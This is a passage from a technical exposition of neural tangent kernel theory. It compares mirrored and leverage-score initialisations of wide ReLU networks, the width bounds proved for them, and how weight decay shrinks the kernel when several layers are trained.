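Zhang and colleagues proposed this construction for networks of any depth and called it antisymmetrical initialisation. They train the difference between the outputs of two copies of a network, divided by √2 to preserve the kernel. In their experiments it sped up training and lowered test error, even for networks outside the kernel regime. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) presents it as a simple way to control how the initial function biases the trained one. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares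 with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) uses the paired form for two-layer ReLU networks.

Some other ways of making the output zero change the kernel. If the output weights are trainable and start at zero, the initial gradient with respect to the hidden weights is also zero. *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space* (2026) shows that this leaves only the output layer's part of the kernel. Pairing can have a similar effect in a deep network if the two units of a pair receive their input from the same lower layers, because their gradients with respect to those layers cancel. Under the symmetric start in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the kernel reduces to the part from the last hidden layer. Pairing two complete copies of the network avoids this cancellation.

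With a substantial penalty, a mirrored start also shortens the required training, because weight decay no longer has to remove f_0 at unseen inputs. In the two-input example with λ = 0.1, training can stop at about t = 10.6 instead of t = 46, well before the activation patterns of a network with 10,000 hidden units change significantly.

### The test bound with a mirrored start

Lee and colleagues do not consider a mirrored start, but their lemmas show how much width it would save. The strictest condition in their test proof still applies: no weight vector may move further than about εΛ0²/(2n²). But with no initial output to suppress, κ can be 1. The movement is then only about (n + √d)/(√m Λ0), as in the training theorem. Keeping it within the limit requires √m ≥ n²(n + √d)/(εΛ0³), up to constants and logarithms, and squaring this gives

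m ≥ (n^6 + n^4 d)/(ε² Λ0^6).

Controlling the error in the kernel before training requires a smaller width, n^4/(ε²Λ0^4). The lemmas assume independent hidden units, but they also apply to the m/2 independent pairs of units, with bounds that are worse by a constant factor.

In the running example, the new width is 10^20, while the published formula, n^10 d/(ε^6 Λ0^10), gives 10^37. The training time falls from 10^9 to 10. Subtracting f_0 gives the same width, because weight decay has almost no effect during training when λ is under the cap.

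Even under the weaker restriction on the width, the ridge has little effect on test predictions. With m = 10^20, λ can be at most 1/√m = 10^(-10). Removing a ridge of that size changes a test prediction by at most about 5 × 10^(-7), far less than the tolerance of 0.1.

### Longer initial weights

Pairing also permits larger initial weights, whose directions change less under an update of a given size. It makes the initial output zero whatever the weights' standard deviation τ. Without it, the initial output is of order τ, so τ cannot be much larger than one.

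Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022) use this freedom in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*. They pair the units and drop the factor 1/√m from the network, which for a ReLU network is equivalent to keeping the factor and making the initial weights √m times as long. When trained without a penalty, their network reaches an arbitrarily small training error with a width of order n²/Λ0², whereas the earlier result of Song and Yang required n⁴/Λ0⁴. In the example, this reduces the width from 10^12 to 10^6, with the same bound on the number of training steps.

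The required width is smaller because fewer ReLUs flip during training. Training still moves each weight vector by about n/(√m Λ0), but the vector is now √m times as long, so the flip probability is smaller by a factor of √m. The kernel then changes by about n²/(mΛ0) instead of n²/(√m Λ0). Keeping this change below Λ0 requires a width of order n²/Λ0². An accurate kernel before training already requires a width of that order, so even longer weights would not help. Munteanu and colleagues note that dropping the factor 1/√m brings no improvement on its own.

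Daniely had already used paired units for random inputs, while this result holds for any inputs with a positive Λ0. The worst-case lower bound is of order n, because the network must fit n arbitrary labels. For classification with logistic loss, the same technique reduces the sufficient width from γ^(-8) log n to γ^(-2) log n, where γ is the margin by which the kernel's features separate the classes.

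Neither result covers a penalty or compares test predictions with those of the kernel method. However, the same scaling can be used in the lemmas of Lee and colleagues, where the movement from weight decay can be left out because it flips no units. Controlling the flips then requires a width of only n³/(εΛ0³), and the larger requirement becomes the n^4/(ε²Λ0^4) needed to control the initial kernel error. The table compares the widths for one test input.

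| Start | Kernel | Training time | Sufficient width | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier κ = εΛ0/n | κ²H | 1/(κ²Λ0) | n^10 d/(ε^6 Λ0^10) | 10^37 |
| Subtracting f_0 | H | 1/Λ0 | (n^6 + n^4 d)/(ε² Λ0^6) | 10^20 |
| Mirrored pairs | H | 1/Λ0 | (n^6 + n^4 d)/(ε² Λ0^6) | 10^20 |
| Mirrored pairs with weights √m times as long | H | 1/Λ0 | n^4/(ε² Λ0^4) | 10^14 |

Only the first row is a published theorem for the penalised network. The others follow from its lemmas.

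### Learning rates from random and mirrored starts

The initial function also affects how quickly the test error falls as the data set grows. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) studies this for fully connected ReLU networks with all layers trained, noisy labels and no penalty. It proves that a sufficiently wide network stays close to the kernel method started from the same kind of random function, at all inputs and all training times. For the kernel method, starting from a random function f_0 and learning a target f* gives the same error as starting from zero and learning f* − f_0. The random start therefore has the same effect on the error as making the target rougher.

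Chen and colleagues measure a function's roughness by expanding it in the kernel's eigenfunctions, with coefficients c_i and corresponding eigenvalues μ_i. The function has smoothness at least s if the sum of c_i²/μ_i^s is finite. A function with s = 1 belongs to the kernel's function space, while s = 0 requires only that the function's average square be finite. They prove that the network's initial output f_0 has smoothness s with probability one if s is below 3/(d + 1), and with probability zero otherwise. In ten dimensions the threshold is 0.27. The difference f* − f_0 is no smoother than f_0, however smooth the target f* is.

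With n training examples in d dimensions and the best stopping time, the squared test error from a random start falls as n^(−3/(d+3)), up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, no stopping time that grows with n gives a faster rate. From a mirrored start, the error falls as n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)) if the target is in the kernel's function space. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 20 times as many examples from a random start and 3.8 times as many from a mirrored start. In 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST image, it takes about 10^79 times as many from a random start.

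Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data in five and ten dimensions, with a smooth target and networks 20 times as wide as the number of examples. They recorded the lowest test error during training and averaged it over 20 runs. In both dimensions, the error fell more slowly with sample size from a random start. This is consistent with the theory, but they tested only a narrow range of sample sizes.

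Chen and colleagues also estimated the smoothness of the functions behind MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and found it far above 3/(d + 1). If the kernel theory described ordinary networks, their random initial outputs should make them perform very poorly on these data. Such networks perform well, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the theory may not explain their success. The argument is strongest for unpenalised networks with initial outputs of order one. Multiplying the initial output f_0 by a small constant leaves the exponent unchanged but reduces the error it causes, possibly enough to make that error unnoticeable at realistic sample sizes.

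Weight decay can remove the slow rate. Hu, Wang and colleagues start from ordinary random weights, and their penalised network still attains the optimal rate of n^(−d/(2d−1)). Chen and colleagues give the same rate for a network whose initial output is zero, adjusted for a sphere in d dimensions being a surface of dimension d − 1. Hu, Wang and colleagues use a larger penalty, which makes the initial output f_0 decay at every input before training stops.

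## Drawing the initial weights by leverage score

A mirrored start changes the signs and possibly the lengths of the initial weights, but their directions stay uniformly random. Lee and colleagues also consider changing the directions. They use ridge leverage scores to identify the hidden units that contribute most to the kernel matrix, and draw those units more often. A network then needs fewer units for its kernel to be accurate before training. But the width their theorem requires does not fall, because keeping the kernel stable during training takes far more units than making it accurate at the start.

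### Initial weights as random features

For a hidden unit with weights w, let Φ(w) be the n by d matrix whose i-th row is x_i if the unit is on for x_i and zero otherwise. The matrix Φ(w)Φ(w)ᵀ then has the entry x_i·x_j wherever the unit is on for both inputs, and zeros elsewhere. Its average over all Gaussian weight vectors is H. Its average over the m units of an actual network is the empirical kernel before training:

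H(0) = (1/m) Σ_r Φ(w_r)Φ(w_r)ᵀ.

An untrained network therefore estimates H from a random sample of m units. Researchers who work on kernel methods call this technique random features and use it to speed up computation. Exact kernel ridge regression takes about n³ operations, whereas ridge regression on s random features takes about ns², which is much less if s is well below n.

The weights can be drawn from a density q other than the Gaussian density p, and multiplying each unit's term by p(w)/q(w) keeps the average equal to H. This is called importance sampling, and a good choice of q makes the estimate vary less from one sample to the next. In *Random Fourier Features for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018), Avron, Musco and colleagues found a good density for kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, where the features are waves of random frequency. Lee and colleagues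 extend this result to vector features, such as the rows of Φ(w).

### Ridge leverage scores and the statistical dimension

The ridge leverage score of a possible hidden unit is

q_λ(w) = p(w) tr[Φ(w)ᵀ (H + λI)^(-1) Φ(w)].

The trace is large if the unit contributes to directions in which H has small eigenvalues, because few other units contribute there. The term λI limits this effect for eigenvalues far below λ, where errors matter little because ridge regression nearly removes those directions.

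Integrating the score over all w gives the statistical dimension,

s_λ = tr[H(H + λI)^(-1)] = Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + λ).

In s_λ, each eigenvector of H counts for the fraction of it that ridge regression keeps. Without a ridge, s_λ equals n. Because the eigenvalues of H add up to n/2, s_λ is at most n/(2λ). Dividing the score by s_λ gives the probability density q = q_λ/s_λ, and leverage score sampling draws the initial weights from q.

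For a ReLU unit, the trace depends only on which inputs activate the unit. Sampling from q therefore changes how often each set of activating inputs occurs. Among units activated by the same set, the weights, including their lengths, have the same distribution as under Gaussian sampling.

The two inputs at 60 degrees allow only four combinations. With λ = 0.1, they have the following values.

| The unit is on for | Share under p | Trace | Share under q | p/q |
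|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | 33% | 3.11 | 63% | 0.53 |
| The first only | 17% | 1.81 | 18% | 0.91 |
| The second only | 17% | 1.81 | 18% | 0.91 |
| Neither | 33% | 0 | 0% | – |

The statistical dimension is 0.87 + 0.77 = 1.64, the sum of the fractions that the ridge keeps of (1, 1) and (1, −1).

With 100 units drawn from q, the diagonal entries of the kernel typically differ from their target of 1/2 by 0.028, compared with 0.05 for Gaussian weights. A Gaussian sample would need slightly more than three times as many units to be as accurate. Most of this gain comes from leaving out the units that are off for both inputs. Redrawing such units from the Gaussian until they are on for at least one input would reduce the error to 0.029. The gain from leaving out units that are off for every input disappears in larger problems, because a unit is off for all of 100 independent random inputs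 with probability 2^(-100).

Leverage sampling helps more when some inputs lie close together and the ridge is very small. If the angle between the two inputs is one degree, only 0.56 per cent of Gaussian units are on for exactly one of them, but these units account for 97 per cent of the small eigenvalue of H. Sampling from q raises their share of the sample to 49 per cent when the ridge is negligible, but only to 3 per cent when λ = 0.1, because the small eigenvalue is about 0.003 and the ridge already suppresses the direction of its eigenvector.

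If the inputs cover the whole sphere evenly, leverage sampling gives no improvement. By symmetry, the trace is then the same for every direction of w, so q is the Gaussian density.

### How many units make the kernel accurate

Let H_q be the initial kernel of m units drawn from q, with each unit's term multiplied by p/q. The theorem of Lee and colleagues concerns a relative accuracy ρ below 1/2 and a ridge λ below the largest eigenvalue of H. If

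m ≥ (3 s_λ/ρ²) log(16 s_λ²/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ

(1 − ρ)(H + λI) ⪯ H_q + λI ⪯ (1 + ρ)(H + λI).

Here A ⪯ B means that vᵀAv is at most vᵀBv for every vector v, so the approximation has a relative error of at most ρ in every direction. In directions with small eigenvalues, this is a much stronger guarantee than a bound on the largest error, although the error it allows never falls below ρλ.

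The proof multiplies everything by (H + λI)^(-1/2) on both sides. It then has to show that the average of the m matrices

Z_r = (p/q) (H + λI)^(-1/2) Φ(w_r)Φ(w_r)ᵀ (H + λI)^(-1/2)

lies within ρ of its mean. The eigenvalues of the mean are μ_i/(μ_i + λ), so they are all below one and add up to s_λ. The trace of Z_r is p/q times the trace in the leverage score, and the definition of q makes this product equal to s_λ for every unit. Leverage sampling gives all units the same total influence, so no rare unit can dominate the average.

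Since Z_r has no negative eigenvalues, its largest eigenvalue is at most s_λ, and so Z_r² ⪯ s_λ Z_r. These facts bound the size and variance of the terms. A matrix version of Bernstein's inequality then shows that the average differs from its mean by more than ρ with probability at most 16 s_λ² exp(−3mρ²/(8s_λ)). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the required number of units, up to a small change in the constant.

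Avron and colleagues use the same argument for single complex numbers instead of vectors. The meta-reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper called the extension to vectors "rather straightforward" and advised against presenting it as a main contribution.

The theorem also holds for weights sampled in proportion to any function that is at least as large as q_λ everywhere, with that function's integral replacing s_λ in the bound. This includes ordinary Gaussian initialization. The trace is at most n/(Λ0 + λ), so p times this constant is an upper bound on q_λ, and sampling in proportion to it is the same as sampling from p. A network with Gaussian weights therefore needs at most about n/((Λ0 + λ)ρ²) units, compared with s_λ/ρ² for leverage sampling.

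In the example with two inputs 60 degrees apart, with ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 4,100 units with weights drawn from q. The largest trace is 3.11, which gives a requirement of about 8,400 units with Gaussian weights. For 100 inputs with Λ0 = 0.1 and a negligible ridge, s_λ is about 100, while n/(Λ0 + λ) is about 1,000.

For Fourier features, the corresponding bound for ordinary sampling is n/λ, and Avron and colleagues show that it cannot be improved in general. For the Gaussian kernel with inputs on an evenly spaced grid, ordinary sampling needs a number of features proportional to n/λ, even when s_λ is much smaller, because it draws too few of the frequencies at the edge of the range that matters.

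### The reweighted network

To use leverage scores in a network, Lee and colleagues draw the initial weights from q and scale each unit's output:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r √(p(w_r(0))/q(w_r(0))) σ(w_r·x).

Each factor is the square root of p/q because the kernel multiplies two gradients, and the product of their factors is p/q. The factors depend only on the initial weights and stay fixed during training, so this is an ordinary two-layer network whose output weights have different sizes. Weight decay therefore still shrinks every prediction at the relative rate λ.

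The theorem for this network has the same conclusion as the theorem for training inputs with Gaussian weights, and the same conditions on κ, λ and the training time. The main text gives the width only as an unspecified polynomial, but the appendix gives it as n^4 d/(Λ0^4 ε), the same as for Gaussian weights.

The proof uses an intermediate target, u_q = H_q(H_q + λI)^(-1)Y, which is the ridge prediction under the finite network's own initial kernel H_q. It first bounds the distance between u_q and u*, which involves no training, and then shows that the trained network's predictions are close to u_q.

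For the first step, Lee and colleagues apply the relative guarantee to the residuals Y − u* and Y − u_q, which gives

‖u_q − u*‖ ≤ λρ√n/(Λ0 + λ),

up to a constant. With s_λ close to n, m units achieve a relative accuracy ρ of about √(n/m). With λ at its cap of 1/√m, the distance is therefore about n/(mΛ0), and a width of n/(εΛ0) is enough.

The second step repeats the induction on weight movement with H_q in place of H. The proof guarantees only that the smallest eigenvalue of H_q is at least Λ0/2, so the convergence rate it guarantees is half the rate for Gaussian weights.

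### Why the proved width does not fall

With 100 inputs in ten dimensions and Λ0 = ε = 0.1, the requirements compare as follows, without constants and logarithms.

| Requirement | Gaussian weights | Leverage score weights |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel is accurate before training | 10^6 | 10^4 |
| The kernel stays stable during training | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| Width stated in the theorem | 10^14 | 10^14 |

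Sampling by leverage score relaxes a condition that was already a million times weaker than the strictest one.

Sampling by leverage score leaves the stability condition unchanged because the reweighting offsets the extra units near their switching point. For the inputs one degree apart, almost half the sampled units are on for exactly one input. These units start very close to switching, so small movements can flip many of them, but each is weighted in the kernel by a factor p/q of only 0.011. In general, the expected total weight of the units that start within a distance R of switching is the same as under Gaussian initialization. Lee and colleagues therefore get the same bound of 2nR on the change in the kernel.

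The cap on λ removes another possible advantage, a statistical dimension s_λ much smaller than n, because that requires a ridge large enough to suppress many directions. One of the lemmas already assumes λ ≤ Λ0/2, which keeps s_λ above 2n/3. In the example, the largest ridge the theorem permits is 10^(-7), and s_λ is then at least 99.9999 out of 100.

Even the improvement from 10^6 to 10^4 comes mostly from a better inequality rather than from leverage sampling. The proof for Gaussian weights bounds the error of each kernel entry separately. With the relative guarantee for Gaussian weights, which has n/Λ0 in place of s_λ, the first step requires n/(εΛ0^1.5) units, or about 3 × 10^4. This better inequality therefore accounts for a factor of about 30, and the sampling for a factor of about three.

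A NeurIPS reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper asked for a discussion of why leverage score initialization did not improve the bounds. Lee and colleagues answered that the width must meet one requirement at initialization and another during training, and that leverage sampling lowers only the first. In a remark at the end of their appendix on leverage scores, they repeat this point and call the benefits "potential", since leverage sampling would reduce the required width if a better analysis of training made the initial requirement the larger one. The abstract's claim of an equivalence under leverage score sampling is therefore correct, but the smaller width suggested in the introduction has not been proved.

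A larger ridge alone does not create that situation. With the penalty of Hu, Wang and colleagues, which is about 9 for 100 inputs, the statistical dimension is at most 5.6, and an accurate initial ridge prediction requires about s_λ n/ε², or 6 × 10^4, units. The movement of the weights still requires about 10^12 units.

The initial kernel set the width in one case, the bound for a test input with mirrored pairs and weights √m times as long. In the example, it required 10^14 units, while controlling the flips required only 10^10. But the intermediate target already removes this excess. With the relative guarantee, about n²/(ε²Λ0²) Gaussian units, or 10^8, are enough to compare the two ridge predictions at the test input. Leverage sampling would reduce this to 10^7. Both numbers are below the 10^10 required for the flips, so the choice of distribution again doesn't affect the width.

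### A factor missing from the proof

The gradient of the reweighted network with respect to w_r contains the factor √(p/q), but Lee and colleagues omit it from the equation they use to bound how far the weights move. Unlike the multiplier κ, which they also omit, this factor can be well above one, and a unit with a large factor moves farther than their bound.

If a unit is on for x_i, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that its trace is at least 1/(H_ii + λ) = 1/(1/2 + λ). So p/q is at most s_λ(1/2 + λ), or about n/2 when the ridge is small. In the worst case every unit moves √(n/2) times as far, and the width needed for stability grows by a factor of n/2. In the example it rises from 10^12 to 5 × 10^13. The published formula happens to give a large enough width here because it contains an unneeded factor of d/ε, which is 100, but that factor would be too small for 10,000 inputs with the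 same d and ε.

Drawing each unit from p or q with equal probability repairs the proof without the extra factor. The sampling density becomes (p + q)/2. The ratio of p to this density is at most 2, so no unit moves more than √2 times as far as the proof assumes. The theorem on kernel accuracy still applies with 2s_λ in place of s_λ, because the new density is proportional to q_λ + s_λ p, which is at least q_λ everywhere.

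The mixture avoids a second problem. One lemma states that q is at least of order p/n for all w. This is false for a unit that is off for every training input, because its trace and its density under q are both zero. The lemma's proof implicitly assumes that every unit is on for a number of inputs proportional to n.

This error is harmless for the training theorem. A unit that is off for every training input adds nothing to H, so leaving it out does not bias the estimate. It would also receive no gradient from the loss. Every unit that can occur under q is on for at least one input, and for such units the bound of 1/(1/2 + λ) on the trace gives the order p/n stated in the lemma.

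### What happens at a test input

Lee and colleagues write that a similar argument covers test predictions under leverage score sampling, but they do not state a theorem for this case. The missing units do not change the expected kernel value between a test input x and a training input x_i, because that value involves only units that are on for both. Only K(x, x) comes out too small, and the ridge prediction does not use it.

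Leaving out the missing units also reduces the network's initial randomness. With Gaussian weights, a unit that is on for x but for no training input adds a random amount to the output at x, which training on the loss cannot remove. In the example with two inputs at 60 degrees, leaving out such units lowers the standard deviation of the initial output at a right angle to both inputs from 0.71 to 0.58, while at the training inputs it stays at 0.71. The initial output is still of order one, so a test theorem would again need a small multiplier, subtraction or mirrored pairs. Mirrored pairs work without any change, because two units with the same weights also have the same factor √(p/q).

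Accuracy at the test input x is a bigger concern, because the scores measure how much a unit matters for the training inputs, and a unit with a low score may still matter for x. Such a unit is rarely sampled and has a large weight p/q, which makes the estimated kernel values at x noisier. Since p/q can be as large as n/2, the variance of a single value can reach n/2 times the corresponding bound for Gaussian weights. Sampling from the mixture of p and q limits the increase to a factor of two.

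### The cost of sampling

Computing a leverage score requires the inverse of H + λI, which takes about n³ operations. Multiplying that inverse by Y gives the coefficients of kernel ridge regression. Anyone who can sample from q exactly can therefore obtain the ridge predictions without training a network.

Sampling the weights also takes computation. A simple method draws w from the Gaussian and accepts it with probability proportional to its trace. Evaluating one trace takes up to n² operations. With the general bound n/(Λ0 + λ) on the trace, each accepted unit takes about 1/Λ0 draws on average when the ridge is small. For 100 inputs and 10^14 units, sampling takes about 10^19 operations, whereas kernel ridge regression takes about a million.

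Zandieh, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Neural Tangent Kernels via Sketching and Random Features*, describe the work of Lee and colleagues as primarily theoretical, with no practical way of sampling the features. Zandieh and Han's method replaces the exact leverage scores with an upper bound. Avron and colleagues had done the same for the Gaussian kernel, using a density that is easy to sample, but the number of features it requires grows exponentially with the input dimension.

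Zandieh and colleagues study the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network in which training also changes the output weights. One part of this kernel comes from the hidden weights and is, up to scaling, the kernel of the network with fixed output signs. It is x·z times a kernel whose features record only whether a random unit is on. They find that about n/(λρ²) of these on/off features, drawn by ordinary Gaussian sampling, already keep the variation small enough. The other part comes from the output weights, and its features are the ReLU outputs. For this part, they multiply the Gaussian density by ‖w‖²/d and scale each sampled vector to length one.

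Both choices leave the directions of the weights uniformly random. In the network of Lee and colleagues, exact leverage sampling changes only those directions. The practical method therefore loses the advantage for close inputs, and its bound contains n/λ instead of s_λ.

Multiplying x·z by the on/off kernel would require a separate feature for every product of a coordinate of x and an on/off feature. Zandieh and colleagues compress this long list with a random linear map that approximately preserves inner products. They prove that the combined features approximate the kernel matrix plus λI within a factor of 1 ± ρ, the first such guarantee for this kernel. Their proof does not extend to deeper networks, because a larger kernel matrix in one layer does not always produce a larger one in the next.

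### Features that stay fixed

The methods of Zandieh and colleagues never train the hidden weights. They compute the features once and fit a linear model to them, so no unit can switch on or off during training, and the number of features only has to be large enough to approximate the kernel accurately. A smaller statistical dimension or a better sampling density therefore directly reduces the number of features needed.

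Zandieh and colleagues' experiments also show how poorly an ordinary random network estimates its limiting kernel. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, their random features gave the best test accuracy for a given number of features, and the gradients of a randomly initialized network gave the worst. On CIFAR-10 images, they compared approximations of a convolutional tangent kernel. Ridge regression classified 65.2 per cent of test images correctly with 42,816 gradient features from a random network, and 72.1 per cent with 16,384 features from a method that compresses a polynomial approximation of the kernel. The exact kernel reached 70.5 per cent but took more than a million seconds, compared with 5,160 for the compressed features. They think the approximation did better than the exact kernel because it adds some extra regularisation.

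The speedup can also reduce accuracy. On a regression problem with 53,500 CT scan records, the random features cut the running time from 72 seconds to about two, but the mean squared error rose from 30.5 to 46.9. On a protein data set with 39,617 records, the time fell from 77 seconds to four and the error hardly changed.

One can also choose the hidden weights using the labels, which don't affect leverage scores. *Sampling weights of deep neural networks* (Bolager, Burak and colleagues, 2023) builds each hidden unit from a pair of training inputs. The weight vector points from the first input to the second, and a bias sets the ReLU's output to zero at the first and one at the second. The method favours pairs whose labels differ a lot relative to the distance between the inputs, because the target function is steep there. It then fits only the output layer, by least squares.

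When two close inputs have different labels, the method of Bolager and colleagues and leverage sampling with a small ridge both favour units that respond differently to the two inputs. When the labels are equal, leverage sampling still favours such units, but the Bolager method never selects the pair, so it uses fewer units where the target is flat. Because this selection depends on the labels, the features no longer estimate H or any other label-independent kernel, and there is no reason to expect the fitted network to match ridge regression with the tangent kernel.

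Bolager and colleagues prove that, for any target function in a class called Barron space, some network of this form has a mean squared error of at most about 3B²/m, where B measures the size of the weights needed to represent the target. In their tests on classification data from the OpenML collection, the sampled networks were about as accurate as networks trained by gradient descent and were orders of magnitude faster to build.

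## Networks with several trained layers

All the widths so far are for networks with one trained layer. Practitioners usually train every layer, and Lee and colleagues state that their equivalence extends to this case. That is plausible for the very weak penalties in their theorems. But the equivalence fails when the penalty is strong enough to change the fit, because weight decay on several layers shrinks the tangent kernel, and extra width does not prevent this.

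### The kernel, layer by layer

Let L be the number of trained layers, counting the output layer. Each of the L − 1 hidden layers turns its input h into √(2/m) σ(Wh), where W is a weight matrix and σ acts on each entry. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's entries. The network has no biases, and all weights start as independent standard Gaussians. The factor 2 makes up for the half of the units that output zero, so an input of length one keeps a length close to one in every hidden layer of a wide network.

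The tangent kernel of this network follows from a recursion that Jacot and colleagues derived for general activation functions. For two unit inputs x and z, it tracks the inner product ρ of their representations in the current layer and the tangent kernel K of the network up to that layer. Both start at x·z, which is the tangent kernel of a linear model. If θ is the angle whose cosine is ρ, adding a ReLU layer changes the two numbers to

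ρ' = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π and K' = K (π − θ)/π + ρ'.

The term ρ' comes from the new output weights, whose gradient is the last hidden representation. The earlier layers affect the output through the new ReLU units, so their contribution K is multiplied by twice the fraction of those units that are active for both inputs. Applying this step L − 1 times gives the kernel of the full network.

For the two inputs at 60 degrees, the recursion gives the following values.

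| Trained layers L | Angle after the last hidden layer | K(x, x) | K(x, z) | Eigenvalue for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5° | 2 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 46.9° | 3 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 38.8° | 5 | 2.11 | 2.89 |

Each layer brings the representations of the two inputs closer together, but the kernel still separates the inputs well. For a small angle θ, the recursion gives K(x, z) ≈ L − L(L − 1)θ/(2π). At θ = 1°, the smaller eigenvalue of the 2 × 2 kernel matrix is 0.3 per cent of the diagonal entry with two trained layers and 1.1 per cent with five.

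A third layer also lets the network fit six equally spaced points on a circle with alternating labels, which a two-layer network cannot do. The eigenvalue of the kernel matrix for that label vector is K(0°) − 2K(60°) + 2K(120°) − K(180°). This is zero for L = 2, even when training also changes the output weights, and 0.67 for L = 3.

### The claim for penalised deep networks

The theory of deep ReLU networks trained without a penalty is well developed. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent find global minima of the training loss in binary classification, for a broad family of loss functions. Suh and Cheng (2024), in *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning*, list six papers showing that the training loss of deep ReLU networks falls at a geometric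 rate. Arora and colleagues, in *On Exact Computation*, proved that the trained network's prediction at a test input matches that of kernel regression.

Lee and colleagues build on these results in a remark and a short appendix. They split the network's training equation into a term from the loss and a term from the penalty. They handle the loss term by citing the work on unpenalised networks, and the penalty term by relying on the ReLU network being piecewise linear in its trained weights.

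The second term is easy to check. As long as no unit switches, the output is linear in the weights of any one layer when the other layers stay fixed. The inner product of a layer's weights with the gradient of f for that layer is therefore f itself. Adding up the L layers gives Lf, so weight decay of strength λ changes every prediction at the rate

−Lλf(x).

The output is homogeneous of degree L in the weights of all layers together, so doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2^L. It is not piecewise linear in these weights, because it contains products of L of them.

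In a remark, Lee and colleagues therefore divide the penalty strength λ by the number of trained layers, L. Training with λ/L instead of λ makes the decay term −λf(x), as in kernel ridge regression. Their appendix instead corrects by scaling up the width by the number of layers, but widening the network does not remove the factor L. If λ is not divided, the natural comparison is with a ridge of Lλ. In a direction where ridge regression with λ keeps 77 per cent of the labels, a ridge of 2λ keeps 63 per cent and one of 5λ keeps 40 per cent.

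The appendix also states a theorem that the prediction of an L-layer network at a test input is within ε of the ridge prediction if κ, λ, the training time and the width satisfy polynomial conditions in n, L, 1/ε and 1/Λ0, some of which also involve d. The theorem does not specify the powers in these conditions, and the argument for it is just the two points about the training equation.

### Decay shrinks the kernel

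The gap is in the first term, because the results without a penalty show that the kernel stays close to its initial value only when the loss alone moves the weights. Weight decay also shrinks the weights, and with several trained layers the kernel depends on their size.

The gradient of a function that is homogeneous of degree L is homogeneous of degree L − 1. The tangent kernel is an inner product of two gradients, so its degree is 2(L − 1). Decay of strength λ on every layer multiplies all weights by e^(−λt), and on its own it therefore multiplies the kernel by

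e^(−2(L−1)λt).

At λt = 1, this shrinks the kernel to 14 per cent of its initial size with two trained layers and to 0.03 per cent with five. In the two-layer network with fixed output signs, the output is homogeneous of degree one in the trained weights, so the exponent is zero and the kernel keeps its size. The same holds for a deep network with only one trained layer.

Dividing λ by L, as the remark suggests, slows the shrinkage but does not stop it. The exponent becomes −2(1 − 1/L)λt, which is −λt for two layers and −1.6λt for five. In a very wide network, the learned part of the weights is too small to affect the kernel over any fixed time. If the initial output is zero, the training predictions then follow

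du/dt = e^(−2(1−1/L)λt) H(Y − u) − λu.

The width does not appear in this equation. A wider network follows the equation more closely, so it differs more from kernel ridge regression, whose kernel H is constant.

The kernel shrinks more before the fit is complete when the ridge removes a larger share of the labels. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the ridge removes a share λ/(μ + λ) of the label component, and kernel ridge regression comes within one per cent of its limit at time t = 4.6/(μ + λ). At that time, λt is 4.6 times the share removed. The following table gives the fraction of the kernel that remains then, with λ already divided by L.

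| Share removed by the ridge | Kernel left, L = 2 | Kernel left, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 93% |
| 10% | 63% | 48% |
| 23% | 35% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% | 3% |

The 23 per cent row is for the two-input example with labels 1 and −1, if λ is again 0.3 times the eigenvalue. Solving the equation for this case gives the share of the labels that each network fits. The middle row uses the time when kernel ridge regression comes within one per cent of its limit.

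| | Only the hidden layer trained | Two layers trained | Five layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share reached | 77% | 62% | 55% |
| Share when the ridge fit is complete | 76% | 59% | 50% |
| Share after nearly three times as long | 77% | 27% | 14% |

The networks with several trained layers do not match the ridge solution at any stopping time. Their predictions rise at first, peak well below the target and then fall. This happens because the kernel weakens during training, which reduces the effect of the loss on the predictions, while weight decay continues at the same rate.

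With two trained layers, one can also show directly that the ridge solution does not minimise the penalised loss. Let S be the sum of all squared weights. At a unit input, the output is at most √(2/m) times the sum of |a_r|‖w_r‖, where a_r is now a trained output weight, and this is at most √(2/m) S/2. Compared with zero weights, the network can therefore lower the squared loss by at most √(2/m) (S/2) Σ|y_i|, while the penalty adds S/2 times its strength. If the penalty strength is at least √(2/m) Σ|y_i|, the penalised loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. In the example, this holds once the network has about 320 hidden units.

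### When the shrinkage is negligible

Under the cap that Lee and colleagues place on λ, the kernel barely shrinks during training. In the running example with 100 inputs, λ is at most 10^(-7), and training takes about 184 units of time with the logarithm included. If a deep network had the same Λ0 and needed the same time, decay would reduce its kernel by 0.004 per cent with two trained layers and 0.015 per cent with five, even without dividing λ by L. The proof can treat a change this small as one more error in the kernel. The theorem in the appendix is therefore credible, since its polynomial conditions allow λ to be as small as the argument needs.

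But a penalty that small has almost no effect. The ridge removes at most λ/Λ0 of any component of the labels, and training has to last at least about 1/Λ0, so the share removed is at most about λT. The same product λT determines how much the kernel shrinks. When all layers decay towards zero, a proof that holds the kernel fixed by keeping λT small therefore also makes the ridge too weak to matter. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable with several decaying layers, whereas in the two-layer network with fixed signs the cap was a weakness of the proof, and a better argument removed it.

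### Penalties that leave the kernel alone

An anchored penalty avoids this problem because the random part of the weights and the kernel both keep their size. It also needs no division by L, because its ridge term comes from the linearised network rather than from homogeneity.

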